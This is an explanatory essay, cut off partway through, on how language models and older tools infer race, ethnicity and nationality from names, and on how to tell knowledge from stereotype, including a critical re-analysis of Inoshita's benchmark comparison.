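# Whether language models infer attributes from names by world knowledge or by stereotype, and how to tell

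## How people and programs infer attributes from names

*Attribute inference from names* means estimating a property of a person, such as nationality, ethnicity or gender, from their name alone or with a little context. *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports that 91% of people with the surname Garcia identified as Hispanic. Someone in the United States who knows only that a person's surname is Garcia can therefore guess "Hispanic" and expect to be right about nine times in ten. The surname doesn't indicate the person's sex, but a first name usually does, since almost everyone called Maria or Jennifer is female. Neither name is enough to determine whether the person is a citizen of the United States, Mexico or Spain.

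Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are good at this task although nobody trained them for it. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, 2026), one such model picked the right nationality out of 99 for about 76% of names, compared with 48% for the best classifier trained for the task. Inoshita attributes the result to "world knowledge". The model's lead could also come from learned stereotypes that often point to the right answer, or from training text about the people named in the test. The question is which explanation holds for which names, and what kind of test could distinguish them.

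### The task and its accuracy ceiling

Inferring an attribute from a name means estimating P(attribute | name), the probability of the attribute given the name. In the US census, the probability of Hispanic origin given the surname Garcia is 0.91. This probability depends on the population as well as the name. In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) had a language model list typical Asian surnames, and the list included Lee. Yet most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black, because Asian voters are rare in Florida. A group's share of the relevant population, regardless of name, is its *base rate*. An estimate that ignores the base rate will be wrong for Florida voters named Lee, even if it captures well which names Asian families use.

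Names also put a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose 60% of the people with a certain name belong to one group and 40% to another. A method that works from the name alone has the same information about all of them, so the best it can do is answer with the larger group every time, and be right for 60%. Mixing the answers in proportion does worse (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%). For a whole test set the ceiling is

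$$\text{best accuracy} = \sum_{n} P(n)\,\max_{a} P(a \mid n),$$

where P(n) is the share of people in the test who have the name n, and a runs over the possible attributes. For the sex of people called John the ceiling is close to 100%. For Harley, Emerson and Quinn, which the Census Bureau lists as almost evenly split between men and women, it is close to 50%. Many surnames lean heavily one way: in the 2010 figures of the U.S. Census Bureau's *Hispanic Surnames Rise in Popularity* (2017), more than 98% of people named Xiong were Asian, almost 98% of those named Yoder were White, and more than 87% of those named Washington were Black.

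The ceiling on accuracy, and even the best guess for a name, depends on who is in the test. Many studies use a *balanced sample*, with equal numbers from each group regardless of the group's share of the population. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, for instance, Dasanaike (2026) drew 2,500 voters from each of four racial categories. Consider an invented surname whose bearers nationally are 70% White and 30% Asian. White people made up 57.8% of the US population in 2020 and Asian people 5.9%, so a balanced national sample includes a much larger fraction of the Asian population than of the White population. Dividing each share by the size of its group gives 70/57.8 ≈ 1.21 for White bearers and 30/5.9 ≈ 5.08 for Asian bearers. About 81% of the surname's bearers in the sample will therefore be Asian, so "Asian" is the better guess in the test even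 though "White" is the better guess nationally.

A method can reliably beat the ceiling only if it has information beyond the name's group shares, such as the person's county of residence or memorized facts about that particular person. For example, a model trained on a footballer's biography may correctly give the footballer's nationality, however ambiguous the name. Comparing a model's score with the ceiling would therefore be informative, but US census data don't give the ceiling for full names, because the Census Bureau publishes first names and last names separately.

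### Looking the name up: frequency tables

The simplest program for the task looks the name up in a table. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* covers every name that occurs at least 100 times in the returns, 156,621 last names and 53,615 first names, and gives a breakdown of the bearers by race and Hispanic origin. The table is based on a count of nearly the whole population. It contains no information about individuals and doesn't link names with similar spellings, so a surname one letter away from Garcia has a separate row or isn't listed.

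Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), the standard method in the United States, combines the surname table with the racial make-up of the place where the person lives. For a group r, a place g and a surname s, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, write it as

$$P(r \mid g, s) = \frac{P(r \mid g)\,P(r \mid s)\,/\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid g)\,P(r' \mid s)\,/\,P(r')}.$$

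Here P(r | g) is the group's share of the local population, P(r | s) is its share of people with the surname nationally, and P(r) is its share of the national population. The denominator sums the same expression over all groups so that the probabilities add up to one. Dividing by P(r) prevents double counting, because P(r | s) already reflects how common the group is nationally. The formula thus replaces the national base rate with the local one.

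Suppose someone named Garcia lives in an invented town where 5% of residents are Hispanic. For simplicity, this example uses two groups, Hispanic and everyone else. Hispanic people were 18.7% of the US population in 2020, and 91% of people named Garcia nationally are Hispanic. The Hispanic term is therefore 0.05 × 0.91 / 0.187 ≈ 0.243, and the term for everyone else is 0.95 × 0.09 / 0.813 ≈ 0.105. The probability that this Garcia is Hispanic is 0.243 / (0.243 + 0.105), or about 70%, well below the national 91%. In a town that is half Hispanic, the probability is 98%.

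The formula assumes that within each group, surname and place are unrelated. Dasanaike and Imai point out that this fails for Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Vietnamese Americans, who share one census category but often have different surnames and live in different areas. Rare names are a bigger practical problem. About 10% of the population has a surname too uncommon for the table, so the surname term cancels out and BISG returns the make-up of the neighbourhood. In the Florida and North Carolina voter files, 16 to 18% of Asian voters have unlisted surnames, compared with 6 to 11% of White voters. Dasanaike and Imai use a neural network trained on the listed surnames to estimate group shares for the unlisted ones.

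BISG produces a probability for every racial group, and reducing these to a single label loses information. When Chasalow and colleagues assigned each Florida voter to the most likely race, they overestimated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points, because a voter with a 60% chance of being White counted as wholly White. When they averaged the probabilities instead, they underestimated the share by 1.4 points.

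Health researchers and political scientists use BISG to measure disparities in records that omit race. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) adopted it to check lenders for discrimination because most lenders outside the mortgage market are not allowed to collect that information, as the bureau explained in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*. The practice is contested partly because BISG disproportionately labels Black voters in wealthy neighbourhoods as White. Its use in checking lenders is also disputed. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the bureau gave up statistical tests for unintended discrimination under the main US credit law, and that consumer advocates opposed the change.

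### Learning from spelling: trained classifiers

Classifiers can label a surname that is missing from every table by using spelling patterns, such as the ending "-ovich" or an initial "Zh". A training procedure adjusts the classifier until it reproduces the known labels for a list of names as well as it can. The classifier can then label names outside the list.

The simplest version in Inoshita's comparison is a support vector machine (SVM) on character n-grams. It splits each name into every run of one to four consecutive characters, so a name ending in "-ovich" yields "ovic" and "vich" among others, and it gives more weight to runs that appear in few names. Training gives each run a score for or against each nationality. To classify a new name, the program adds up the scores of its runs and picks the nationality with the highest total. It does not record where in the name each run occurs.

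Recurrent networks process a name's characters in order, carrying a running summary from each character to the next. Sood and Laohaprapanon (2018), in *Predicting Race and Ethnicity From the Sequence of Characters in a Name*, trained one on Florida voter registrations. Wood-Doughty, Andrews and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Twitter User Demographics from Names Alone*, used character-level networks to predict gender and ethnicity from Twitter users' names and screen names. Parasurama (2021), in *raceBERT*, replaced Sood and Laohaprapanon's recurrent network with transformers, the design also used in today's language models, and improved on their results by 4.1% overall and by 15 to 17% for non-White names.

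Transformers of this kind have usually been trained on other text first. Two of Inoshita's six classifiers, CANINE and XLM-RoBERTa, had already been trained on large multilingual text collections before Inoshita *fine-tuned* them, that is, trained them further on labelled names. XLM-RoBERTa's collection covered more than 100 languages. Neural classifiers therefore differ less sharply from language models than the usual contrast suggests, in which classifiers learn only from their training list and language models have world knowledge.

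The labelled lists vary enormously in size. Inoshita's classifiers had 60,277 training names for 99 nationalities, or about 600 each. According to *NameBERT* (2026), NamePrism, an academic classifier from 2017, trained on 74 million labelled names from 118 countries, collected from email contacts and Twitter. A classifier that loses to a language model after training on about 600 names per nationality might have done much better with more.

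### Asking a language model: zero-shot prompting

A language model gets its abilities mainly from *pre-training*, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the text of websites, books, news and other documents, totalling trillions of word fragments. Nobody labels the names in this text, but many of its sentences place a name next to a nationality, a religion or an ethnic group. Dasanaike argues that this is why a separate list of labelled names adds little for a capable model.

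In *zero-shot prompting*, the researcher asks the model a question without giving it any labelled examples. Dasanaike's prompt for American voters tells the model that it is an expert in American onomastics (the study of names), gives a full name and a county, and asks for exactly one of five categories: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian or Other. Using this prompt, the best model in the main comparison classified 83.8% of a balanced Florida sample correctly, compared with 78.0% for a version of BISG that also used first and middle names. Inoshita's prompt includes the list of 99 nationalities and asks for the five most likely in order of confidence. Neither prompt asks for a probability, so the model returns a label or a ranking, whereas BISG gives probabilities.

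"Zero-shot" describes only the prompt, and the model may already have encountered the names or the people in training. Inoshita held back a tenth of the names for testing, which kept those entries out of the classifiers' training list but could not remove them from the language model's pre-training text. The names came from name2nat, a collection built from Wikipedia, which is the kind of text developers use to train language models. For some test names, the model may therefore have processed an article that gives the person's nationality in its opening sentence, while the SVM could learn only from the spelling of other people's names.

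### Where the right answers come from

Scoring any of these methods requires a list of correct answers. For race and ethnicity, researchers prefer self-reports. Florida and North Carolina record the race that voters state when they register, which is why those two states appear so often in this literature. Most states, including California, do not collect this information.

Where self-reports are missing, researchers sometimes have people judge attributes from appearance. Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues (2026), in *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities*, hired seven undergraduates to record the apparent race and gender of US computer science faculty from their web photographs. In a check of the coding, the judgements agreed on gender every time and on race 89% of the time. These labels record how a person looks to a stranger, which may differ from how the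 person would answer. Barnes and colleagues also surveyed the faculty, though only 15% replied. Their final procedure used name-based tools where the predictions were high-confidence and the photographs elsewhere, and it matched the survey answers on race for 92% of respondents and on gender for 98%.

Other labels are set by law. India reserves some parliamentary and state assembly seats for members of the Scheduled Castes and others for the Scheduled Tribes, so a reserved seat establishes its holder's group, and Dasanaike uses it as the label. Citizenship is also set by law, but nationality datasets built from Wikipedia record how the encyclopaedia describes people, which can differ from their legal citizenship if they are emigrants or dual citizens. These datasets also cover only people well-known enough to have an article, whose names may not be typical of their countries.

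Some datasets take race labels from more than one source. *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023) uses self-reported race where a voter record has it and otherwise converts an ethnicity field to race, counting German, Irish and English as White and Chinese, Indian and Japanese as Asian. The conversion can't be reversed, since several ethnicities share each race label.

Nationality, ancestry and ethnicity are easily confused. Nationality is membership of a state, ancestry is where a person's forebears came from, and ethnicity is membership of a group that the person or others recognise, in categories that vary by country. NamePrism uses separate classifiers for nationality (39 groups) and ethnicity (six US categories). An American citizen named Kim whose grandparents emigrated from Seoul has American nationality and Korean ancestry, and her US census category is Asian. If a model answers "Korean",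 it is wrong on a nationality test but right on an ancestry test.

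## What counts as knowledge and what counts as a stereotype

Inoshita credits the language model's lead to world knowledge, and sceptics suspect stereotypes. Evidence that a model has knowledge does not rule out stereotypes, because under some definitions a claim can be both. Knowledge must be true and well supported, while a stereotype is a generalisation about a social group, though writers disagree about what else it requires. For example, "Most people named Garcia in the United States are Hispanic" is true, and the census supports it. Someone who applies it to a new colleague named Garcia is also judging her by a generalisation, and whether that makes it a stereotype depends on the definition.

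The direction of the inference matters too. Familiar stereotypes go from a group to a trait, as in "Asians are good at maths", while attribute inference goes from a name to a group. The probabilities in the two directions can be very different. For example, 91% of people named Garcia are Hispanic, but only a small minority of Hispanic people are named Garcia. A model might use a stereotype to infer the group, in effect comparing each name with an image of the typical group member. Or it might get the group right and then add stereotyped traits, such as a low income.

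### Three accounts of stereotype

Blum (2004), in *Stereotypes And Stereotyping*, gives the narrowest account. Blum defines stereotypes as false or misleading generalisations about groups, held in a way that makes them largely immune to counterevidence. A false belief about a group is therefore not a stereotype if the person readily gives it up when the evidence contradicts it. Blum imagines learning as a child that people from the American Midwest are unfriendly, then travelling there, finding them no different from anyone else and dropping the belief at once.

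Blum also rejects the common idea that stereotypes contain a "kernel of truth". A group having some stingy members doesn't support the stereotype that the group is stingy, because every group has some. Comparisons between groups also give stereotypes little support. One group may have a larger share of rich people than another even if most people in both are not rich, but "they are rich" implies that most of the group is. Blum would rather call the stereotype false or misleading and state any true comparison separately.

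Blum describes several ways people resist evidence. They may overlook a contrary case, treat it as an exception, retreat from "all" to "most", or accept it during the encounter and then carry on as before. A chatbot usually does the last of these. If a user tells it that a certain Garcia is Filipino, it will typically accept the correction but give the old answer in a new conversation, because its parameters have not changed. A model with perfectly accurate associations would do the same, so a fair test of resistance has to take place within one conversation.

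On Blum's account, an association can be a stereotype even if it shows only in behaviour and the person doesn't believe it. For example, white pedestrians who clutch their bags when a Black man walks past may never have formed the thought that Black people are dangerous. We can therefore apply the account to language models without first deciding whether they believe anything.

The best objection to Blum is that some stereotypes are true. Beeghly, in *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*, illustrates this with *Nguyen v. INS*, a 2001 US Supreme Court case. American law made it harder for fathers than for mothers to pass on citizenship to a child born abroad outside marriage. The government defended the rule partly by arguing that mothers are more likely to form close ties with their children. Justice Kennedy, in the majority, considered this true and reasonable, and so denied that it was a stereotype.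 Justice O'Connor replied in dissent that "an impermissible stereotype may enjoy empirical support". If Kennedy is right about what the word means, showing that a generalisation is accurate is enough to show that it isn't a stereotype.

Blum answers that true generalisations raise moral problems of their own and deserve separate treatment. Applied to names, though, the narrow definition has the awkward result that "Garcia, therefore probably Hispanic" is not a stereotype, whatever a model does with that inference.

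Erin Beeghly has defended a much broader definition since 2015. Puddifoot (2026), in *Book Review*, quotes the version in Beeghly's latest book, where to stereotype an individual is to "judge that person by group membership". Such a judgement may be true or false, and harmless or wrong. Beeghly argues that the wrong cases have no single fault in common. They can involve prejudice, disrespect or unequal treatment, which often but not always occur together.

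Puddifoot worries that under this definition everyone has been stereotyped, which makes it harder to agree on whose experience should guide judgements about the wrongful cases. If bearers of a surname count as a group, the definition also implies that BISG stereotypes every voter it scores, as does any other method that works from names. We then can't use the word to distinguish a careful estimate from a careless one.

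The social psychologist Lee Jussim treats the accuracy of stereotypes as something to measure. Jussim, Stevens and Honeycutt (2018), in *Unasked Questions About Stereotype Accuracy*, define stereotypes as people's beliefs about groups and their individual members. To score such a belief, a researcher records it and compares it with a criterion such as census data. A dislike of the Dutch, or the view that girls should wear pink, can't be scored because there is no criterion to compare it with.

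Jussim, in *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, counts more than 50 studies of stereotype accuracy. In a typical study, students might estimate the college graduation rates of five demographic groups, and the researcher would correlate their estimates with census figures. Nearly all the correlations exceed 0.5 when researchers average the estimates over many people, and about half do for single individuals. Fewer than 5% of effects in social psychology are that large. Jussim notes two exceptions. Beliefs about national character often fail to match personality tests, and beliefs about political opponents generally exaggerate real differences.

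These correlations are large for social psychology but less impressive as a measure of accuracy. A correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation. Correlations also don't detect exaggerated differences between groups. If three groups graduate at rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, and someone guesses 10%, 30% and 50%, the correlation is 1 even though the guesses double every difference. Researchers detect this error with difference scores, which compare each guess with the true figure.

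Bian and Cimpian raise a more basic objection to Jussim, which is that many stereotypes contain no number to compare. They rely on a distinction between statistical and generic beliefs, which Imperfect Cognitions' *The Cognitive Structure of Social Stereotypes* (2017) explains with examples. "One in three humans has brown eyes" expresses a statistical belief, while "sharks attack swimmers" expresses a generic one, which specifies no frequency. People accept the generic statement "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" although few mosquitoes do. Jussim replies that Bian and Cimpian have no data on how many stereotypes are generic, and that people with no grasp of the numbers could not produce estimates that track the census.

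The reply works for people whom a researcher has asked for numbers, but it leaves open how they think when they meet someone and nobody asks. The same difficulty arises with language models, because Dasanaike's and Inoshita's prompts ask for labels instead of numbers. A model that answers "Hispanic" for "Garcia" could have an underlying estimate of 55% or 99%.

An accurate belief about a group can also lead to a bad judgement about a person. Trakas (2025), in *Introduction to the book symposium*, describes Puddifoot's view that whether applying a stereotype brings someone closer to the truth depends on several factors, not only its accuracy. According to Cardiff University's *The Multiple Ways to Criticise Stereotyping*, critics therefore don't have to prove a stereotype inaccurate before objecting to its use. For example, the national figure for Garcia is correct, but anyone who applies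 it unchanged in a town with few Hispanic residents will be overconfident.

Computer science research rarely reflects these disputes. *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings* (Shejole and Bhattacharyya, 2025) presents a dataset for training programs to detect stereotypes. It defines a stereotype as an overgeneralisation that most of a society endorses. It attributes to Beeghly the view that stereotypes are universal generalisations, but Beeghly argues that many are not universal, which is why some can be true. The paper labels statements without overgeneralisation "information", even if they are false. A program trained on these categories can learn to recognise sweeping claims, but its classifications are weak evidence of whether a claim is true.

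### Accurate beliefs, discrimination and wronging

Economists face a similar problem when they study employers. They call discrimination statistical when an employer judges applicants by their group's average because individual ability is hard to observe, and taste-based when the employer simply dislikes the group. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (2019), Aislinn Bohren, Kareem Haggag, Alex Imas and Devin Pope point out that the employer may have the averages wrong. Suppose an employer offers one group lower wages because he mistakenly thinks it is less productive than another. A researcher who assumes that employers know the true averages will attribute the lower offers to dislike. To find the real cause, the researcher can ask what the employer believes the averages are, or supply the correct ones and see whether the offers change. Both methods also work for language models. A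 researcher can ask a model what share of people named Lee in Florida are Asian, then provide the correct figure and see whether its answers about individual voters change.

Philosophers disagree about whether even a well-supported racial generalisation can wrong someone. Their standard case is the Black historian John Hope Franklin, whom a woman at a Washington club took for an attendant and told to fetch her coat. Suppose nearly all the Black people in the building were staff, so that her guess was likely to be correct. Rima Basu, in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), holds that the belief itself can wrong him, whatever she does next. Renée Bolinger, in *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Some) Racial Generalizations* (2020), sees the fault in treating the matter as settled when it is only probable, because people who do so repeatedly expose the same group to the same mistake.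 Sarah Moss, in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), argues that the woman should keep in mind that Franklin may be an exception, and that she then doesn't know even that he is *probably* an attendant. Opponents reply that beliefs should be judged only by the evidence for them, and that the wrong lies in what she did or how little she checked. Beeghly, in *The Constitutive Claim* (2022), disagrees, arguing that stereotyping can amount to discrimination even if a person never voices it or acts on it. Accuracy figures can't settle this dispute, but the dispute affects what a program should output. Bolinger's objection applies to a program that records someone as "Black", but much less to one that records a 70% probability.

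### What knowledge could mean for a model

Philosophers hold that knowledge requires more than true belief, because a lucky guess can also be true. It is unclear whether language models have beliefs, but researchers can look in a model's behavior for several things that usually come with knowledge.

The weakest standard is that the output is true. A model can meet it by *individual recall*, which means answering from memory about the particular person. This is a kind of knowledge, but it doesn't help with strangers who share the name.

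A stronger requirement is reliability on new cases. A model has *name-level knowledge* if its information about which groups bear a name or part of a name, and how often, also applies to people it has never read about. Some philosophers, following Alvin Goldman, would require nothing more for knowledge, which they define as true belief from a reliable process. But a process that is reliable in one population may not be in another, as the surname Lee shows.

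Someone who knows a fact can usually also combine it with others. In the BISG example, learning which town a person named Garcia lives in should lower the estimate from 91% to about 70%. A model that stays at 91% has not used the evidence, and one that drops to 10% has moved in the right direction but too far.

A model can also use knowledge to reason further. It can justifiably infer from the surname Kim that a person probably has Korean ancestry, but not that the person needs a visa to live in the United States. The test is whether the model draws the inferences that the name supports and avoids those it doesn't.

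A census table is reliable for the names in it but doesn't respond to evidence, and BISG responds only to evidence about place. Nobody would say that either understands names, so a system can have the first three abilities with little that deserves to be called world knowledge. A model can also have all four abilities for common American surnames and none for Nigerian ones, so knowledge needs to be judged name by name, or at least region by region.

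### Hard cases

Two hypothetical models label 1,000 people who share a surname, 600 of whom are Hispanic. Both models label everyone Hispanic, so each is right 600 times. Asked for the probability that a person is Hispanic, one gives 60% and the other 95%. Adding up the probabilities gives an estimate of 600 Hispanic people from the first model and 950 from the second. If a clinic sends Spanish-language letters only to people whose probability is above 90%, it sends none using the first model and 1,000 using the second, including 400 to people who aren't Hispanic. The models are equal if judged only by whether their labels are true. Bohren and her co-authors would call the clinic's reliance on the second model inaccurate statistical discrimination if it led to worse treatment. Beeghly's definition doesn't distinguish between the models, because both judge people by group membership.

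A caricature can also produce correct answers. Suppose a model guesses "French" only when a name fits the image of a Frenchman called Pierre. It will be right about most Pierres but wrong about French citizens called Mehdi and Pierres from Quebec. It will score very well on a test set with many Pierres, but its errors will all follow the caricature: it will miss group members with untypical names and wrongly include outsiders with typical ones. A model with good name-level knowledge also makes mistakes, but mostly on names that several groups share, and its stated confidence is lower for those names.

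A true association can be demeaning. Blum gives the example that Latino students had the highest dropout rate of any major ethnic group in American schools. A teacher who treats a particular Latino student as a likely dropout does him an injustice, but one who watches for early signs of trouble and offers help sooner may be using the same fact well. Because harm depends partly on what someone does with the information, truth and harm need to be measured separately.

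Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, took such separate measurements, though for associations in stories and not for guesses from names. They had 23 language models write stories of about 200 words in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, out of 79 possible values such as "Jewish" or "low income", and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. The model chose everything else. This produced 2,844 stories per model and language, about 650,000 in total. Three language models then extracted the character's other attributes from each story. The researchers kept a pair of attributes *a* and *b* if the link was statistically significant and

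$$\text{lift}(a,b) = \frac{P(b \mid a)}{P(b)} \ge 2,$$

that is, if *b* was at least twice as common among characters with *a* as among all characters. They found 1,580 such associations.

Le Jeune and colleagues then recruited 247 people in the United Kingdom, who judged 50 associations each, so about eight people saw each one. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether the association reinforces a harmful stereotype, and also judged whether the pattern is frequent in real-world data. The researchers counted an association as harmful if the median answer to the first question was "agree" or stronger.

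Each model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations, along with around 200 benign ones. Of the 50 associations rated most harmful, the panel judged 26 frequent in reality and 18 not frequent, and reached no verdict on 6. All 23 models tended to give non-binary characters jobs in the arts, which the panel considered both harmful and frequent. Twelve models made characters in business, finance and law Jewish unusually often, which the panel considered harmful but not frequent. If the panel is right about the frequencies, a definition of stereotypes that requires them to be false would exclude about half of the associations rated most harmful.

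The frequency answers are opinions that nobody checked against records. They are also uneven, since the panel accepted a link between farm work and illiteracy but rejected one between low income and illiteracy. The instructions told participants that the two questions were independent, which probably encouraged different answers. The panel was 90% White and came from a single country. The study therefore supports the claim that people can distinguish harm from frequency, but it doesn't show which associations are true.

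Le Jeune and colleagues also asked the models to rate how harmful the associations were. The models' average ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.62, so they matched human judgments fairly well, but the models still produced the harmful associations in their stories. Only asking a model about stereotypes will therefore not reveal which ones appear in its writing.

A single label can lead a model to add many other traits. In the English stories, 46% of Christian characters came from South or Central America, 48% were immigrants and 78% had low incomes. The income figure is partly due to situations that involve poverty, such as applying for food stamps. But the harmful associations with "Christian" were mostly about education, literacy and origin rather than religion. Le Jeune and colleagues conclude that the label was standing in for working-class Latin American immigrants. A surname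 could similarly suggest an ethnicity, and then everything the model associates with that ethnicity.

### Four questions that can be tested

"Knowledge or stereotype" therefore breaks up into at least four questions, and one name can get different answers to each.

1. **Is the association true?** The researcher compares the model's answer with records for the population in question. "Garcia, probably Hispanic" is true of the United States as a whole. "Lee, probably Asian" is false of Florida voters.

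2. **Is it overstated?** This requires probabilities, or answers about many people with the same name, because a label is equally right or wrong at 60% and at 95%. The comparison is with the share of the name's bearers who belong to the group.

3. **Does it yield to evidence?** The researcher adds a relevant fact, such as the town where the person lives or the person's own description, and checks whether the answer moves in the right direction and by a reasonable amount. An irrelevant fact should leave it where it was.

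4. **Does it spread to traits the name does not support?** A surname table supports a guess about ethnicity. It has no information about honesty, intelligence or skill at work, so a model that changes its assessment of these when only the surname changes is going beyond what the table can justify, even if its guess about ethnicity was correct.

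## The argument from the performance gap to world knowledge

The main argument that language models use world knowledge is based on Inoshita's comparison, in which they outperformed trained classifiers by a large margin. But the models and the classifiers differed in more than world knowledge, and a model that relied on stereotypes might have scored just as well.

### What Inoshita compared

The names come from a dataset that Park built in *name2nat* from a June 2020 copy of English Wikipedia. For each article about a person, Park's program took the title as the name and the most frequent nationality word in the article's categories as the label. The labels therefore include "English" and "Welsh" alongside "British", and "Tamil" alongside "Indian".

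Inoshita kept the 99 nationalities with at least 500 names and capped each at 800. That left 75,345 names, of which 60,277 were for training, 7,534 for tuning and 7,534 for testing. The test set is nearly balanced, with 50 to 80 names per nationality.

Six classifiers learned from the training names. Besides the SVM, CANINE and XLM-RoBERTa, they were fastText (a shallow network that works on short runs of characters), a convolutional network (CNN) that scans for character patterns of several lengths, and a recurrent network (BiLSTM) that processes the name in both directions. The language model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, which Inoshita prompted in six ways:

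- *Zero-shot* gives only the task and the list of nationalities.
- *Few-shot* adds 14 solved examples, one per region.
- *Chain-of-thought* has the model analyse the name's sounds and suffixes before it answers.
- *Self-consistency* asks five times and takes the most frequent answer.
- *Least-to-most* has the model choose a continent, then a region, then a nationality.
- *Self-reflection* has the model review its first answer and correct it if necessary.

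Inoshita also ran separate tests in which the methods had to name one of 14 regions or one of six continents. The table gives the percentage of correct first answers, averaged over three runs.

| Method | 99 nationalities | 14 regions | 6 continents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 48.1 | 68.2 | 76.7 |
| fastText | 25.3 | 45.9 | 57.3 |
| CNN | 42.5 | 63.7 | 74.0 |
| BiLSTM | 40.2 | 64.7 | 74.4 |
| CANINE | 45.0 | 68.3 | 77.6 |
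| XLM-RoBERTa | 44.6 | 69.0 | 78.0 |
| Zero-shot | 75.9 | 71.5 | 82.6 |
| Few-shot | 73.0 | 69.7 | 85.4 |
| Chain-of-thought | 70.9 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Self-consistency | 76.3 | 71.0 | 82.4 |
| Least-to-most | 61.9 | 66.1 | 83.2 |
| Self-reflection | 77.6 | 75.1 | 84.7 |

Even the worst prompt beat the best classifier on nationality by almost 14 points, and the best prompt beat it by 29.5. The gap is smaller when each method may give five answers. CANINE's top five included the right nationality for 73.3% of names, and the top five produced with self-reflection included it for 89.3%. The classifiers often had the right country in their top five but ranked another one above it.

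### The argument in steps

Inoshita's reasoning has four premises:

1. The language model's lead is too large to come from the kind of character patterns that classifiers learn.
2. When the model is wrong, it tends to pick a country in the right region, so it has grasped roughly where the name belongs.
3. The lead is largest for the finest categories, where spelling gives the least help.
4. The model also does well on rarer nationalities.

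Inoshita concludes that the model has structured knowledge of how names relate to nations, languages and cultures, and suggests that it infers which cultural sphere a name belongs to, which goes "beyond mere pattern matching".

The argument is an inference to the best explanation, so its premises must be true and rival explanations must fit the results less well.

### The size of the lead and the size of the training list

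The classifiers were trained on only about 600 names per nationality, while GPT-4.1-mini was trained on its whole pre-training text, so we can't tell from the result whether GPT-4.1-mini learned differently or just learned from more data. A model that learned only from pairs of names and nationalities, as the classifiers did, would also have outperformed them if it had seen millions of pairs.

Park's training list has 890,248 names, but Inoshita used fewer than a tenth of them because of the cap. The cap kept Americans, who make up 241,772 of Park's names, from dominating the training data. But 80 of the 99 nationalities reached the cap, and most of these had more names available. Inoshita could have trained the same classifiers on longer and longer lists and tested them on the same 7,534 names. If accuracy had levelled off near 50%, the objection about training size would fail.

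The SVM beat both pre-trained transformers on nationality, but the transformers did slightly better on regions, where most categories had thousands of training names. Inoshita attributes the reversal to the transformers' general knowledge of languages and cultures. It would also occur if transformers need more training names per category than an SVM does.

Two larger classifiers can't be used to measure the effect of more data. One is Park's own recurrent network, which was trained on all 890,248 names and labelled 55.1% of its test names correctly. That is seven points above Inoshita's SVM, but the tests are too different to compare the scores. Park's test is harder because it has 173 labels. It is also very uneven. Labelling every name "American" would score 27%, compared with about 1% on Inoshita's test. Almost half the names belong to Americans, Canadians, Australians or people labelled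 English or British, groups that share many names.

The other is *NameBERT*, by Cong Ming, Ruixin Shi and Yifan Hu, who fine-tuned a multilingual transformer on 1.34 million names of academic authors. They took each author's country from the university address on their publications. The classifier labelled 69.9% of its own test names correctly, choosing among 99 countries, though not the same 99 as Inoshita's. This test set is also uneven, and China, the United States and France dominate it. Accuracy fell to 55.2% on Park's Wikipedia names, which come from a different source than the training names.

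Ming, Shi and Hu also tested language models, on a sample of up to 50 academics per country. GPT-5 got 58.6% right, GPT-4o 54.4% and Claude 3.5 46.5%. GPT-5 is a stronger model than GPT-4.1-mini, yet it scored 17 points lower than GPT-4.1-mini did on Inoshita's names with the same kind of prompt. One likely reason is that a university address is a poor guide to nationality, since a Chinese researcher in Toronto counts as Canadian. When GPT-4o judged whether names were plausible for their assigned countries, it accepted 84% overall but only about 60% for African countries. Another possible reason is that Inoshita's names belong to people with Wikipedia articles, whom a model may remember. The figure of "about 76%" is one model's accuracy on one list of names and doesn't measure the accuracy of language models in general.

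*NameBERT* doesn't report its classifier and GPT-5 on the same sample, so the classifier's 69.9% against GPT-5's 58.6% doesn't show that the classifier is better. Macro-F1, which gives every country equal weight and penalises both missed members and false alarms, comes closest to a fair comparison. GPT-5 scored 0.521 on the balanced sample. The classifier scored 0.349 on its uneven test and 0.416 on a more even one from which GPT-4o had removed implausible names. Macro-F1 also depends on the make-up of the test, but these scores suggest that a classifier trained on over a million names still does worse than GPT-5 on small countries.

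Inoshita's test also put the language model at a disadvantage in two ways. The classifiers were trained on a balanced list, so they learned that all nationalities are about equally common, which the prompt didn't mention. The classifiers could also learn from examples how the dataset separates "English" from "British", a distinction that depends on the wording of Wikipedia categories. Since the language model still did better, it probably has information about names that the classifiers lacked. But the classifiers had so little training data that the comparison is a poor way to judge how much.

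### Near misses

Inoshita writes that the model predicted the right region in 86.2% of cases even when the nationality was wrong. If that were so, its errors would be strikingly good. But the counts in the paper's own error analysis show that the 86.2% includes the correct answers:

| Answer | Zero-shot prompting | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality right | 5,703 | 3,292 |
| Nationality wrong, region right | 788 | 1,743 |
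| Both wrong | 1,043 | 2,499 |

For the language model, the published figure is

$$\frac{5{,}703 + 788}{7{,}534} = 86.2\%.$$

A correct nationality automatically brings the correct region with it, so this number mostly restates accuracy. The share of *wrong* answers that fall in the right region is

$$\frac{788}{788 + 1{,}043} = \frac{788}{1{,}831} = 43.0\%,$$

and for XLM-RoBERTa it is

$$\frac{1{,}743}{1{,}743 + 2{,}499} = \frac{1{,}743}{4{,}242} = 41.1\%.$$

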